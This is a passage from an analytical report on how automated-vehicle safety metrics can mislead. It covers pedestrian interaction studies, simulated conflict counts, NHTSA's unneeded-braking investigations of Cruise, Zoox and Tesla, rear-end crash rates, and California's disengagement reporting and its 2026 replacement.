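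Field evidence for this is limited. In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues analyzed 22 hours of video of automated shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) cite that work for the claim that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front of a vehicle that always stops. Video of passers-by can show them stepping in front of a shuttle, but researchers would have to follow the same people over repeated encounters to show that they learned to do so.

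Soni and Fox ran an experiment with 27 volunteers, each of whom made 20 crossings in front of a small automated vehicle that did not always yield. In their model, the vehicle and the pedestrian each repeatedly choose to go fast or slow. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but is never certain to, so neither can count on the other giving way. The volunteers' behavior fitted this pattern well at distances between one and four meters. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested situations, but that figure is a poor measure of their boldness because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the results toward an even split.

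The conditions were also very artificial. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps to match it. They behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing three seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect a value in the millions for real traffic. A human operator on board could stop the vehicle at any moment and did so three times. The volunteers in those incidents said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. This happened in only three of the 540 crossings, but in those cases people did exploit a stop they believed was guaranteed. The experiment had no comparison group with a vehicle that always yielded, so it does not measure how much yielding changes behavior.

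Zou, Ogle and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings*, came closer to such a comparison. Fifty people in virtual-reality headsets crossed a four-lane road in traffic made up of automated cars, which slowed only for a pedestrian who stepped into their path. When the cars showed a yellow light to signal that they were willing to negotiate, people waited 1.8 seconds less at the curb, even though the cars behaved the same with and without the light. When the researchers added groups of cars that never yielded and showed a blue light, people waited 2.1 seconds longer than with the yellow light alone, though part of the extra wait may be the time those groups took to pass. The effect of the yellow light suggests that pedestrians' expectations affect how long they wait, although the participants faced no physical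 danger from the virtual cars.

Other observations suggest more cooperation. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) found that, in an area shared by pedestrians and vehicles, pedestrians changed their path in 36% of encounters, those standing nearby made way in another 13%, and pedestrians stopped to give way in 7%. These figures come from chance encounters, and people might behave differently after months of experience with cars that always stop.

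Automated cars do not always stop either. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to cross a San Francisco street. Pedestrians there have little reason to assume that every robotaxi will yield, so the city is not yet a clean test of Millard-Ball's prediction.

### Conflict counts in traffic simulations

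To study a street full of automated cars, researchers have to simulate one. They take a traffic simulator whose vehicles follow rules meant to represent human drivers, give some of the vehicles different rules to represent automated cars, and compare the number of conflicts. The result depends heavily on the rules they choose. Morando, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Safety Impact of Autonomous Vehicles Using Simulation-Based Surrogate Safety Measures*, describe an earlier study whose simulated automated cars had no random variation in their driving and needed larger gaps to merge or turn. They write that these cars were "more cautious than human drivers and therefore had fewer potential conflicts". Such a result is circular, because conflicts fall when researchers write rules that avoid them.

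Morando and colleagues tried to avoid this by letting automated cars follow more closely than human drivers do. At 70 km/h, one of their two sets of rules makes a car aim for a gap of about 10 meters instead of 19. They simulated an hour of peak traffic at a Melbourne intersection and found 863 conflicts when all cars had human drivers and 412 when all were automated.

This is a harder test, but it is still partly circular. The rules also gave the automated cars steadier speeds, with targets of 69 to 71 km/h, compared with 65 to 75 km/h for human drivers. Cars traveling at nearly equal speeds seldom have a short time to collision (TTC), even when they are 10 meters apart. That distance becomes dangerous when the car in front brakes hard and the car behind detects the braking late, and the study did not simulate detection failures.

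Morando and colleagues also counted an encounter between two automated cars as a conflict only at a TTC of 0.75 seconds or less, compared with 1.5 seconds for any encounter involving a human driver. When they raised the limit for automated pairs to one second, roughly 280 more encounters at the intersection counted as conflicts, and the reduction in conflicts there shrank from 52% to about 20%. At a roundabout, the reduction shrank from 62% to 29%. They give no total with the 1.5-second limit applied to every encounter, so their results do not show whether automated cars would have fewer conflicts by the human standard.

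They chose the shorter limit because automated cars can react faster than people. This is sensible in principle, since a limit based on human reaction times may flag encounters that a quicker system handles easily. But it assumes that the car will react quickly, which a safety study should test. In Tempe, Uber's radar detected Elaine Herzberg well before the crash, yet the system did not brake in time. A faster reaction also does not shorten the braking distance.

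The human side of the comparison is uncertain too. *An Assessment of Safety-Based Driver Behavior Modeling in Microscopic Simulation* (2022) simulated 2,667 vehicles at one intersection with two models of human car-following. With the default model of VISSIM, the simulator that Morando and colleagues used, 31 vehicles had a TTC of one second or less. With the other model, 210 did. The choice of human driving model can thus change the count by a factor of nearly seven, while Morando and colleagues' switch to automated cars cut it by at most 65%, a factor of just under three. The count also depends on the simulator. VISSIM produced the fewest conflicts of the simulators compared in TFHRC's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation*, a report from the US government's highway research center.

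*From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) notes that almost all surrogate safety measures come from the paths of vehicles that are not going to crash, and proposes simulating drivers' errors explicitly. For automated cars, the equivalent would be to simulate late detections and wrong predictions at rates taken from real software. *From conflicts to crashes* converts simulated conflicts in central Athens into an estimated crash rate for automated cars. A crash rate is more useful than a conflict count, but the estimate still depends on the driving rules used in the simulation.

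### When a lower count is good evidence

Larger margins prevent some crashes. In the left-turn example, suppose the planner estimates an oncoming car's speed at 15 meters per second when it is actually 20. With a T of five seconds, the vehicle may pull out when the car is 75 meters away. The car then arrives in 3.75 seconds, before the vehicle has cleared the lane. With a T of eight seconds, the car is at least 120 meters away and takes at least six seconds to arrive, two more than the vehicle needs to clear the lane. The extra eight seconds of waiting protect against a realistic error. Increasing T to 12 seconds would add protection only against much larger errors, which are presumably rarer.

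Waymo's crash record is at least compatible with this. GrowSF's *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025), from a San Francisco advocacy group, summarizes the company's own study of 56.7 million miles. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Generous margins may have contributed, but so may sensors that cover all directions and the absence of tired or drunk drivers, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

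A falling conflict count is most convincing when the new software version makes the same turns in the same traffic as the old one and waits no longer, because the drop can't then come from longer waits or from avoiding difficult places. The developer should count conflicts per turn instead of per mile and record the turns that the vehicle declined. Roadside cameras are better for this than the vehicle's own sensors, because they also capture pedestrians the vehicle failed to detect and near misses among the cars behind it. The developer should also use the same TTC limit for both versions and check that the improvement holds at several limits, in case encounters have only moved just past one of them. Even then, *Implementing and evaluating safety metrics for CAVs*, Connected Places Catapult's report for the British transport ministry, considers TTC inadequate as a safety metric on its own.

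If the wait gets longer, a developer can estimate how much of the improvement comes from waiting alone. In the example, a rise in the mean wait from 3.6 to 4.5 seconds implies that T rose from 5 to 5.5 seconds. That increase is enough to eliminate every conflict, even if the vehicle perceives and predicts traffic no better than before.

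## Unneeded braking and rear-end crashes

When an automated vehicle brakes for a threat that isn't there, the person behind it is usually most at risk. That risk depends on how hard the vehicle brakes, how close the person is and how soon they react.

### How much room a following driver needs

Suppose two cars are traveling at 15 meters per second (34 mph). The driver of the second car reacts 1.5 seconds after the first begins to slow, and then brakes at 6 m/s².

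If the lead car also brakes at 6 m/s², it slows by 9 m/s during those 1.5 seconds, and the gap shrinks by 6.75 meters. The cars then slow at the same rate, so the follower keeps closing at 9 m/s and the gap shrinks by another 9 meters in the second before the lead car stops. The follower needs a further 6.75 meters to stop, for a total of 22.5 meters.

If the lead car brakes at only 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 3.4 meters while the follower reacts. The follower then brakes harder than the lead car and matches its speed 1.5 seconds later, after closing another 3.4 meters, so it needs a starting gap of at least 6.75 meters. Comparing only where the two cars would stop gives 3.75 meters, but with that gap they would collide while both were still moving.

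A driver 15 meters behind therefore avoids a crash in the second case, but in the first hits the lead car at a closing speed of 9 m/s (20 mph).

Surprise matters because it lengthens the reaction time. Let v be the starting speed, r the reaction time, a the lead car's deceleration and b the follower's. If both brake equally hard, the gap needed is v × r. If the follower brakes harder and matches the lead car's speed before it stops, the gap needed is

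gap = a b r² / (2(b − a)).

| Follower's reaction time | Gap needed if the lead car brakes at 3 m/s² | Gap needed if it brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 3.0 m | 15.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 6.75 m | 22.5 m |
| 2.0 s | 12.0 m | 30.0 m |
| 2.5 s | 18.75 m | 37.5 m |

Drivers who see a red light or a child near the road expect the car ahead to slow, and may already have a foot over the brake. If the car brakes for a shadow, the driver behind has no warning until its brake lights come on. A driver following 15 meters behind a car that brakes at 6 m/s² just avoids hitting it by reacting in one second, but would hit it if the reaction took 1.5 seconds. A hard-braking rate counts braking for a shadow the same as braking for a child or a red light.

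A follower who is catching up needs even more room. If the lead car brakes at 3 m/s², a motorcyclist approaching at 18 m/s with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs 17.25 meters instead of 6.75. Several crashes that regulators have investigated involved someone approaching quickly from behind.

### The Cruise, Zoox and Tesla investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has investigated General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, Amazon's Zoox, and Tesla over unneeded braking. The figures below come from NHTSA's closing file on each company, titled *ODI Resume* (2024 for Cruise, 2025 for Zoox and 2026 for Tesla).

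| | Cruise | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | December 2022 to August 2024 | May 2024 to March 2025 | February 2022 to June 2026 |
| Vehicles | 1,194 | 258 | 695,000 |
| Crashes | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Injuries | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Outcome | Recall, with new software | Recall, with new software | No recall; software updates in early 2022 |

The Cruise case began with three rear-end crashes that caused two injuries, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) states that in each crash, its vehicle braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind. All three Cruise vehicles had a safety driver on board.

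NHTSA collected 7,632 hard-braking events, which it selected by deceleration and other thresholds "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". That is about 760 events for each of the 10 crashes to which it thought Cruise had contributed. The ratio is a poor measure of the danger of unneeded braking, since an unknown share of the braking was justified. All four injury crashes involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists.

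Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related to the braking. It traced the braking to wrong predictions of what road users close behind would do, less precise sensing at very short range, and mistaken reactions to risks ahead. It fixed the problem with updates to perception, prediction and planning, but disagreed that the braking called for a recall. It had told NHTSA that unexpected braking was much rarer in its vehicles than among human drivers, though its recall report gives no figures. Even if unexpected braking was rare overall, the defect occurred when somebody was close behind, when braking is most dangerous.

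NHTSA closed the case partly because Cruise's data showed fewer hard-braking incidents after the updates. Raising the braking threshold could have produced the same drop, but it would also have made the vehicles miss more threats. Better prediction is a more convincing remedy, but the public file has no count of missed threats that would confirm Cruise's vehicles still braked when they needed to.

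Two crashes within five days led to the Zoox investigation. On April 24, 2024, in Las Vegas, a Zoox test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a nearby cyclist while a motorcyclist behind it was accelerating, apparently to overtake. On April 28, in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind another test vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. Both motorcycles hit the vehicles from behind, and Claims Journal (2025) reports that both riders were injured.

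Zoox updated its test fleet in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis in November, and told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred. It argued that the situations were too rare and the harm too slight to count as a defect, but agreed to a recall in March 2025.

Tesla's case concerned driver assistance, not ADS. The investigation opened with NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), which covered 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. By the end, the agency had received 1,182 complaints directly and 25,731 reports from Tesla, some of them about the same incidents. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the pavement. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, which a robotaxi's passenger cannot do.

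Following distance helps explain why there were no crashes. A follower who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² would lose between 2 and 16 meters of gap in such an event. A driver who keeps even a one-second gap at 65 mph is 29 meters behind. NHTSA likewise concluded that following vehicles had not lost enough distance to cause a collision. It stressed that closing the case was not a finding that there was no defect.

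Complaints to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla's updates may explain much of the drop, but complaints had also risen around recalls and news coverage, and some owners may have stopped reporting a problem they were used to. The complaint count is therefore also a surrogate metric, and it can fall because people lose interest in reporting.

NHTSA also contacted Tesla about its robotaxis weeks after they started work in Austin in June 2025, because videos showed them braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* does not link any of those crashes to sudden braking. In November 2026 the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks whose radar could mistake objects in the next lane for vehicles ahead. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency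 braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports no injuries. Land Line also reports that a federal investigation of false braking in Freightliner trucks, begun in 2023, was still open that month.

None of these files shows that tuning to a metric caused the braking. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists the cause as "NR", for not reported. In Tesla's case, NHTSA found that some of the data coincided with the company's change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, which suggests a perception problem. A link to tuning is still plausible. If a planner is scored on predicted collisions with a cyclist beside the vehicle, braking at the slightest doubt improves its score, and making a motorcyclist behind swerve doesn't lower it unless the score includes following traffic. Zoox's description of its software as reacting "over-cautiously" is consistent with this explanation,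 but also with an ordinary prediction error.

### Share of crashes and rate per mile

The claim that automated cars are hit from behind unusually often comes partly from early California collision reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of reports from September 2014 to March 2017. Most of those crashes were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one, usually at or near zero speed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports 16 rear-end collisions, two of them simulated. In all but one of the 16, the other vehicle hit the automated one.

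These are shares of crashes, and a share can rise while the rate per mile falls. *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, put Waymo's overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. It found that Waymo's driverless vehicles hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Rear impacts from other vehicles therefore made up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes (0.60 / 0.32 is about 1.9), even though they were rarer per mile.

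*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison by crash type. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025 and is the study that GrowSF summarizes. Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and its rate of intersection crashes that set off an airbag was 91% below (76% to 98%). The abstract does not list rear-end crashes among the types that fell significantly, though the study found no type that was significantly worse. ScienceBlog describes a slight increase in Phoenix in crashes where another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

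Waymo's more recent figures, which have not gone through peer review, are clearer. Waymo counts 57 rear-end crashes with a reported injury, compared with an expected 102 for human drivers over the same distance. If the benchmark is exact and only Waymo's count varies by chance, 57 crashes are compatible with a true reduction of 28% to 58%. Waymo also counts 21 rear-end crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 35, and marks that difference as significant. It did not do so in an earlier edition, when the numbers were 17 and 26. These totals include both crashes in which a Waymo vehicle hit another vehicle and crashes in which it was hit, so the institute's separate rates are better evidence on braking.

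### What distorts the comparison

Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, but ADS operators must report contacts far too slight for most drivers to call the police. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), a study of California reports from 2015 to 2019, counts 63 Waymo crashes in 4.1 million test miles. That is 15 per million miles, about eight times Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 1.9 reported crashes. Minor contacts probably account for much of the gap. Low-speed rear-end bumps are likely to be common among them, so a raw comparison exaggerates how often other drivers hit automated cars from behind. Citing systematic problems in California's police data, Waymo stopped showing comparisons with police-reported crashes on its public safety page in 2025, though it still offers them for download (Waymo, 2025).

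Researchers can instead keep only the ADS crashes that an ordinary person would have reported, but then they depend on what operators wrote. Jang tested this with a language model that used the operator's narrative to classify each crash as reportable or not. In 237 of the 512 crashes where the operator named a police agency on the form, the narrative did not mention the police and the model classified the crash as unreportable. Such omissions bias the comparison in the automated vehicle's favor.

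City driving also affects the figures, because dense traffic and frequent stops create more chances per mile for a rear-end crash than average American driving does. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates within San Francisco. Automated vehicles with safety drivers crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers, and Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often.

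Robotaxis are also often empty. The people injured in a rear-end crash are often in the car in front, so there may be no injuries when that car is an empty robotaxi. Jang found no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes and estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in injuries between ADS and human crashes. Injury counts can therefore make rear-end crashes involving robotaxis look rarer than they are.

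Many of the automated vehicles were stationary when another vehicle hit them. Waymo's 2020 data include eight real crashes in which its vehicle had been driving straight and was stopped or slowing gradually, six of them at a traffic control such as a red light. These crashes are poor evidence of unneeded braking. But a vehicle can also be stationary at impact because it has just stopped suddenly. In the first example, a driver following at 20 meters would hit the lead car at 5.5 m/s about 0.6 seconds after it had stopped, and a crash report would correctly describe the lead car as stationary.

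Jang found that in rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, automated vehicles hit another vehicle 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The human ratio is 1, since every rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. The method assumes that other drivers hit an automated vehicle only in proportion to how much it drives. If it brakes abruptly, they will hit it more often, and the lower ratio will make it look better at avoiding rear-end crashes than it is.

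Jang looked for this bias by comparing how often vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, which was 52% for ADS vehicles and 65% for human-driven ones. Because ADS vehicles were not stationary more often, Jang sees no sign of the bias. But another vehicle can hit a braking car before it stops, so the lower ADS figure does not rule out abrupt braking. The ratio shows that automated vehicles seldom run into the car in front, but not whether they brake more abruptly than necessary.

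### How fault can flatter a developer

Police and insurers usually blame the driver behind for a rear-end crash, which is reasonable in law because drivers should leave room to stop. But when engineers use a count of at-fault crashes to guide development, it gives them no reason to remove unneeded braking, because nearly all the crashes that braking causes are blamed on the driver behind.

The earlier invented example of a braking threshold shows how misleading at-fault crashes can be as a metric. Suppose that crashes after unneeded braking are always the follower's fault, and crashes after missed threats are always the vehicle's. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 reduces at-fault crashes from 0.8 to 0.1 per 100,000 miles but raises all crashes from 1.0 to 1.7. At a threshold of 0, at-fault crashes fall almost to zero, but the total rises to 5. Tuning to at-fault crashes therefore makes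 the threshold too low, while tuning to the hard-braking rate makes it too high.

When an automated vehicle was hit from behind, NHTSA examined its braking as well as the point of impact, rather than assuming it had driven well. As a result, NHTSA found that Cruise's vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes and Zoox's to four. A count based on legal fault might have included few or none of these crashes.

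Insurance claims have a similar weakness. Jang cites a 2024 study by Di Lillo and colleagues that found large reductions in third-party liability claims (claims by other people against the vehicle's insurer). A motorcyclist who runs into the back of a robotaxi will often have trouble winning such a claim, even if the robotaxi braked unnecessarily.

The way operators describe crashes can also bias the count. In 26 crashes, the contact points on the vehicles indicated that the ADS vehicle had hit the other one, but Jang's language model identified only seven of these from the narratives. Jang attributes this to how operators frame their reports, though the model may have misread some of them. Jang bases the main estimate on contact points, which are harder to present favorably than a written description.

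Waymo's published comparison avoids having to assign fault by counting crashes "regardless of who was at fault". A developer looking for unneeded braking would also need to record how hard the vehicle braked in the seconds before each rear impact, what it was braking for, and how close the vehicle behind was. Keeping the same records for near misses would capture events that crash counts omit, such as a motorcyclist swerving in time to avoid a collision.

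## Takeover and disengagement counts

A takeover count falls when the software makes fewer mistakes, but also when the person supervising the vehicle tolerates more of them. For more than a decade, California required companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to report such a count every year, and journalists and campaigners used the reports to rank the companies.

### What the California reports counted

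The old rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the company had detected a failure of the technology or when safe operation required the test driver to take manual control immediately. Companies reported to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on the twelve months to November 30. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology or a person had initiated it. They also reported each vehicle's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

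In practice the company decided which takeovers met this definition. A driver who takes over because a cyclist looks too close can't know whether safety "required" it, and a company judging the question afterwards has an interest in the answer. The California DMV's reading of the rule also seems to have varied. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for later changes to the rules describes the old duty as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is much broader than the text of the regulation.

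The descriptions of causes did little to clarify this. The law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020) found that Toyota Research Institute described almost all its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", a label that covered any kind of disengagement. Several companies wrote "perception discrepancy", which could mean anything from a precaution to an extremely hazardous malfunction. Others reported "planned" disengagements, some of which may have been deliberate tests.

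### Miles per disengagement as a ranking

Companies publicized their miles per disengagement when the figure was favorable. In February 2019 Waymo announced on its blog that its figure had risen from 5,600 miles to 11,000, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). Robohub called disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams report different things, but still concluded from the figures that only Waymo and Cruise showed signs of real capability.

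By August 2020 Waymo was among the critics. Fenwick quotes a tweet in which Waymo said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into the company's technology. Fenwick also quotes a chief executive in San Francisco who called the reports "woefully inadequate" for judging whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use. Companies have an interest in disclosing less, but Waymo did well in the ranking it criticized.

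The rankings continued anyway. The table shows figures for the last full reporting year, which ended in November 2025, from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...* by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

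Consumer Watchdog used the figures to argue that Nuro, which supplies the driving system for a planned Uber robotaxi, was not ready. When the DMV released the data in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), it said the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Zoox's lead over Waymo is hard to interpret. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. Even the low end is above Waymo's figure, but the two companies may have tested on different streets and given their drivers different instructions. The figures also leave out commercial driverless service, because companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit. By the spring of 2026, Waymo's whole fleet was driving more miles in a week than the 3.3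 million test miles counted here.

Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Disengagements more than doubled while total miles fell, so chance can't explain the change. The cause could be worse software, harder streets, or drivers who intervened sooner.

An earlier comparison has the same problems. Lampinen's *Beyond disengagements and miles* gives 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo, 0.082 for Cruise and 38.8 for Lyft. The rates and mileages imply about 110 disengagements for Waymo and 68 for Cruise, so the gap between their rates could easily be due to chance. Lyft's rate is about 500 times Waymo's, probably because its system was less capable, but this doesn't show that Lyft's test cars were more dangerous to other road users, since a driver took over each time.

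### How easier routes raise the figure

Suppose a company drives 100,000 test miles, 80% of them on highways and 20% in the city. Its safety drivers take over once every 20,000 miles on highways and once every 1,000 miles in the city. That makes 4 highway takeovers and 20 city ones, or an average of 4,167 miles per takeover. If the company instead drives 95% of its test miles on highways, the average rises to 10,256 miles with the same software.

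With h as the share of miles on highways, the formula is

miles per takeover = 1 / (h / 20,000 + (1 − h) / 1,000).

The city term dominates because takeovers are twenty times as frequent in the city. The table adds two other companies with different software. The last column shows what each company would score if its cars drove 80% of their miles on highways.

| Takeover rate on each type of road | Share of miles on highways | Highway takeovers | City takeovers | Miles per takeover | Miles per takeover at 80% highway |
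|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 4 | 20 | 4,167 | 4,167 |
| Original | 95% | 4.75 | 5 | 10,256 | 4,167 |
| Twice the original | 95% | 9.5 | 10 | 5,128 | 2,083 |
| Half the original | 50% | 1.25 | 25 | 3,810 | 8,333 |

A company whose drivers take over twice as often on every type of road can therefore rank above the original by staying on highways. A company that has halved its takeover rate on both types of road scores worst of all if it drives half its miles in the city, where it probably has the most to learn.

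The last column corrects for this, but nobody could calculate it from the California reports, which gave the road type for each disengagement but only total miles for each vehicle. Even with miles by road type, a quiet suburb at dawn and a city center at rush hour would both count as "street".

Waymo announced in 2019 that its miles per disengagement had risen from 5,600 to 11,000. In the example, increasing the highway share from 80% to about 92% is enough to produce a rise that large. There is no evidence that Waymo did this, and its software may well have improved that much. Fenwick reports that some people in the industry accused competitors of easing their routes over time to make it look as if they were progressing, but names no company.

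### Narrow definitions and testing elsewhere

A company can also raise its miles per takeover by counting fewer takeovers. For example, it can simulate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and report only the cases that end in a collision. Suppose the simulation predicts contact in three of the 24 takeovers in the first row of the table. Miles per takeover then rises from 4,167 to 33,333 without any change in software or routes. Simulation is a reasonable way to sort takeovers by severity, but using it as a filter would exclude a case where the vehicle would have passed a cyclist at 20 centimeters. The result also depends on the simulated cyclist behaving like the real one.

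The reports covered only public roads in California, so companies could do their least flattering tests elsewhere. The reports could also make a company look worse than it was. Fenwick quotes Jack Stewart, a transport reporter, who describes a company that tests a new and faulty software version near its Californian headquarters while its commercial service runs smoothly in Arizona.

Some companies stayed out of the count. Uber refused to get a California testing permit, and techyes' *Google waymo self driving car disengagement dmv california* suggests that the reporting requirement was "likely a factor", though this is a guess about Uber's motives. Tesla has reported no test miles in the state since 2019 and only 562 since 2016, according to *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit to Test Its Robotaxis*. EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026) notes that the service Tesla launched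 in California in July 2025 uses human drivers.

The reports also excluded systems that a human must constantly supervise, such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which fall below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation. Buyers therefore could not use the reports to check a miles-per-intervention figure in an advertisement for such a system. Owners might take over because the car is too slow, or switch the system off before a difficult junction. These events have no legal definition, unlike a test fleet's disengagements, so whoever compiles the figure decides which ones count. The figure also depends on where owners choose to use the system, just as a test fleet's figure depends on its routes.

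### Safety drivers who wait longer

During testing, the safety driver's job is to prevent crashes that the software would otherwise cause. If a company wants fewer takeovers, the driver can reduce the count by waiting longer for the software to correct itself.

Suppose a test vehicle is traveling toward a pedestrian at 15 m/s. A driver who decides to intervene needs one second to get a foot on the brake, and the vehicle then slows at 6 m/s². The vehicle travels 15 meters before the driver brakes and another 18.75 meters before it stops, so the driver must decide to intervene at least 2.25 seconds before the vehicle would otherwise reach the pedestrian.

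Suppose also that in 100,000 miles there are 200 such encounters in which the software has not begun to brake three seconds ahead. It brakes late but sufficiently in 198 of them and never brakes in the other two. At 2.25 seconds ahead, it still has not begun to brake in 50 of the 200, and at 1.75 seconds, in 20.

| Time left when the driver decides to intervene | Takeovers | Miles per takeover | Outcome when the software never brakes |
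|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 200 | 500 | Stops 11 meters short |
| 2.25 s | 50 | 2,000 | Stops just in time |
| 1.75 s | 20 | 5,000 | Hits the pedestrian at 9.5 m/s (21 mph) |

Waiting until 2.25 seconds quadruples the figure without causing a collision, but it uses up all the spare distance. Waiting another half second raises the figure to ten times the original but causes two collisions. Real reaction times vary, so even a driver who aims for 2.25 seconds would sometimes be too late.

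Some takeovers are unnecessary, and sudden braking by a human can surprise the driver behind just as the software's can. A company may have good reason, then, to train its drivers not to intervene whenever they have a doubt. But miles per takeover can't show when that training has gone too far. Looking at takeovers and collisions together would reveal the problem in the example, but only after the vehicle had hit someone. Recording the time and distance remaining at each takeover would reveal it earlier.

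In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, a 2019 post on his blog 4brad, Brad Templeton argues that California was measuring how good the prototypes were, when the public interest lay in how safely they were tested. A poor prototype may endanger nobody if its driver is alert and intervenes early, while a much better one may be dangerous if its driver hesitates. Ranking companies by disengagements rewards the company with the better prototype. Templeton warns that the metric pushes companies toward unsafe choices, but he cites no case of a company telling its drivers to delay intervening.

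Uber reportedly had a target for takeovers in 2018. The Tempe crash doesn't show that the target made Uber's operator reluctant to intervene, because she wasn't watching the road.

In a comment below the post, Templeton suggests using the safety record itself, and making a robotaxi crash cost the company two or three times what it would cost a negligent human driver. The company would find it harder to avoid this penalty by redefining an event, because someone outside the company has suffered the damage. But the penalty applies only after a crash, so it can't guide weekly updates.

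### California's new rules

California abolished disengagement reports in new rules that took effect on April 28, 2026. Companies had argued in many comments to the DMV that drivers often disengage the system for routine reasons and that other events are more closely linked to safety. The DMV agreed and wrote that it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful metric of an automated driving system's safety performance.

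Companies began sending monthly reports on August 26, 2026, under the schedule in California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). What they must report depends on the type of permit:

| Permit | Takeovers after a system failure | Immobilizations | Braking events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Monthly | No | Monthly |
| Driverless testing | No | Monthly | Monthly |
| Deployment | Quarterly, for Level 3 systems | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 systems | No |

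All of them must also report crashes and miles driven.

The closest replacement for a disengagement is a takeover in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving. Companies must report every such case "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they cannot simulate each takeover and leave out the harmless ones.

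The narrower definition also reduces the pressure on safety drivers, since a precautionary takeover no longer counts against the company. But the company still has to decide whether a malfunction occurred. For example, every sensor and computer might work normally, but the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stop at the curb, and the driver has to brake for her. The company could report this, since the rule lists software issues among the causes and includes cases where performance is "degraded", or it could argue that nothing malfunctioned. If companies take the second view, some of the takeovers that matter most will go unreported.

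An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops and people must intervene to move it. The reports cover how long the vehicle was stopped, how it was moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. Counting these events gives companies a reason to fix vehicles that become stranded in traffic. Too much pressure to lower the count could also lead companies to tune vehicles to keep moving when the software can't resolve a situation and stopping is safest.

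Companies must now report hard braking, but only during testing. An event counts only if the vehicle decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The DMV chose these limits partly to avoid over-reporting braking that might be appropriate. It also dropped a proposed requirement to explain the causes of each event, which companies had called burdensome.

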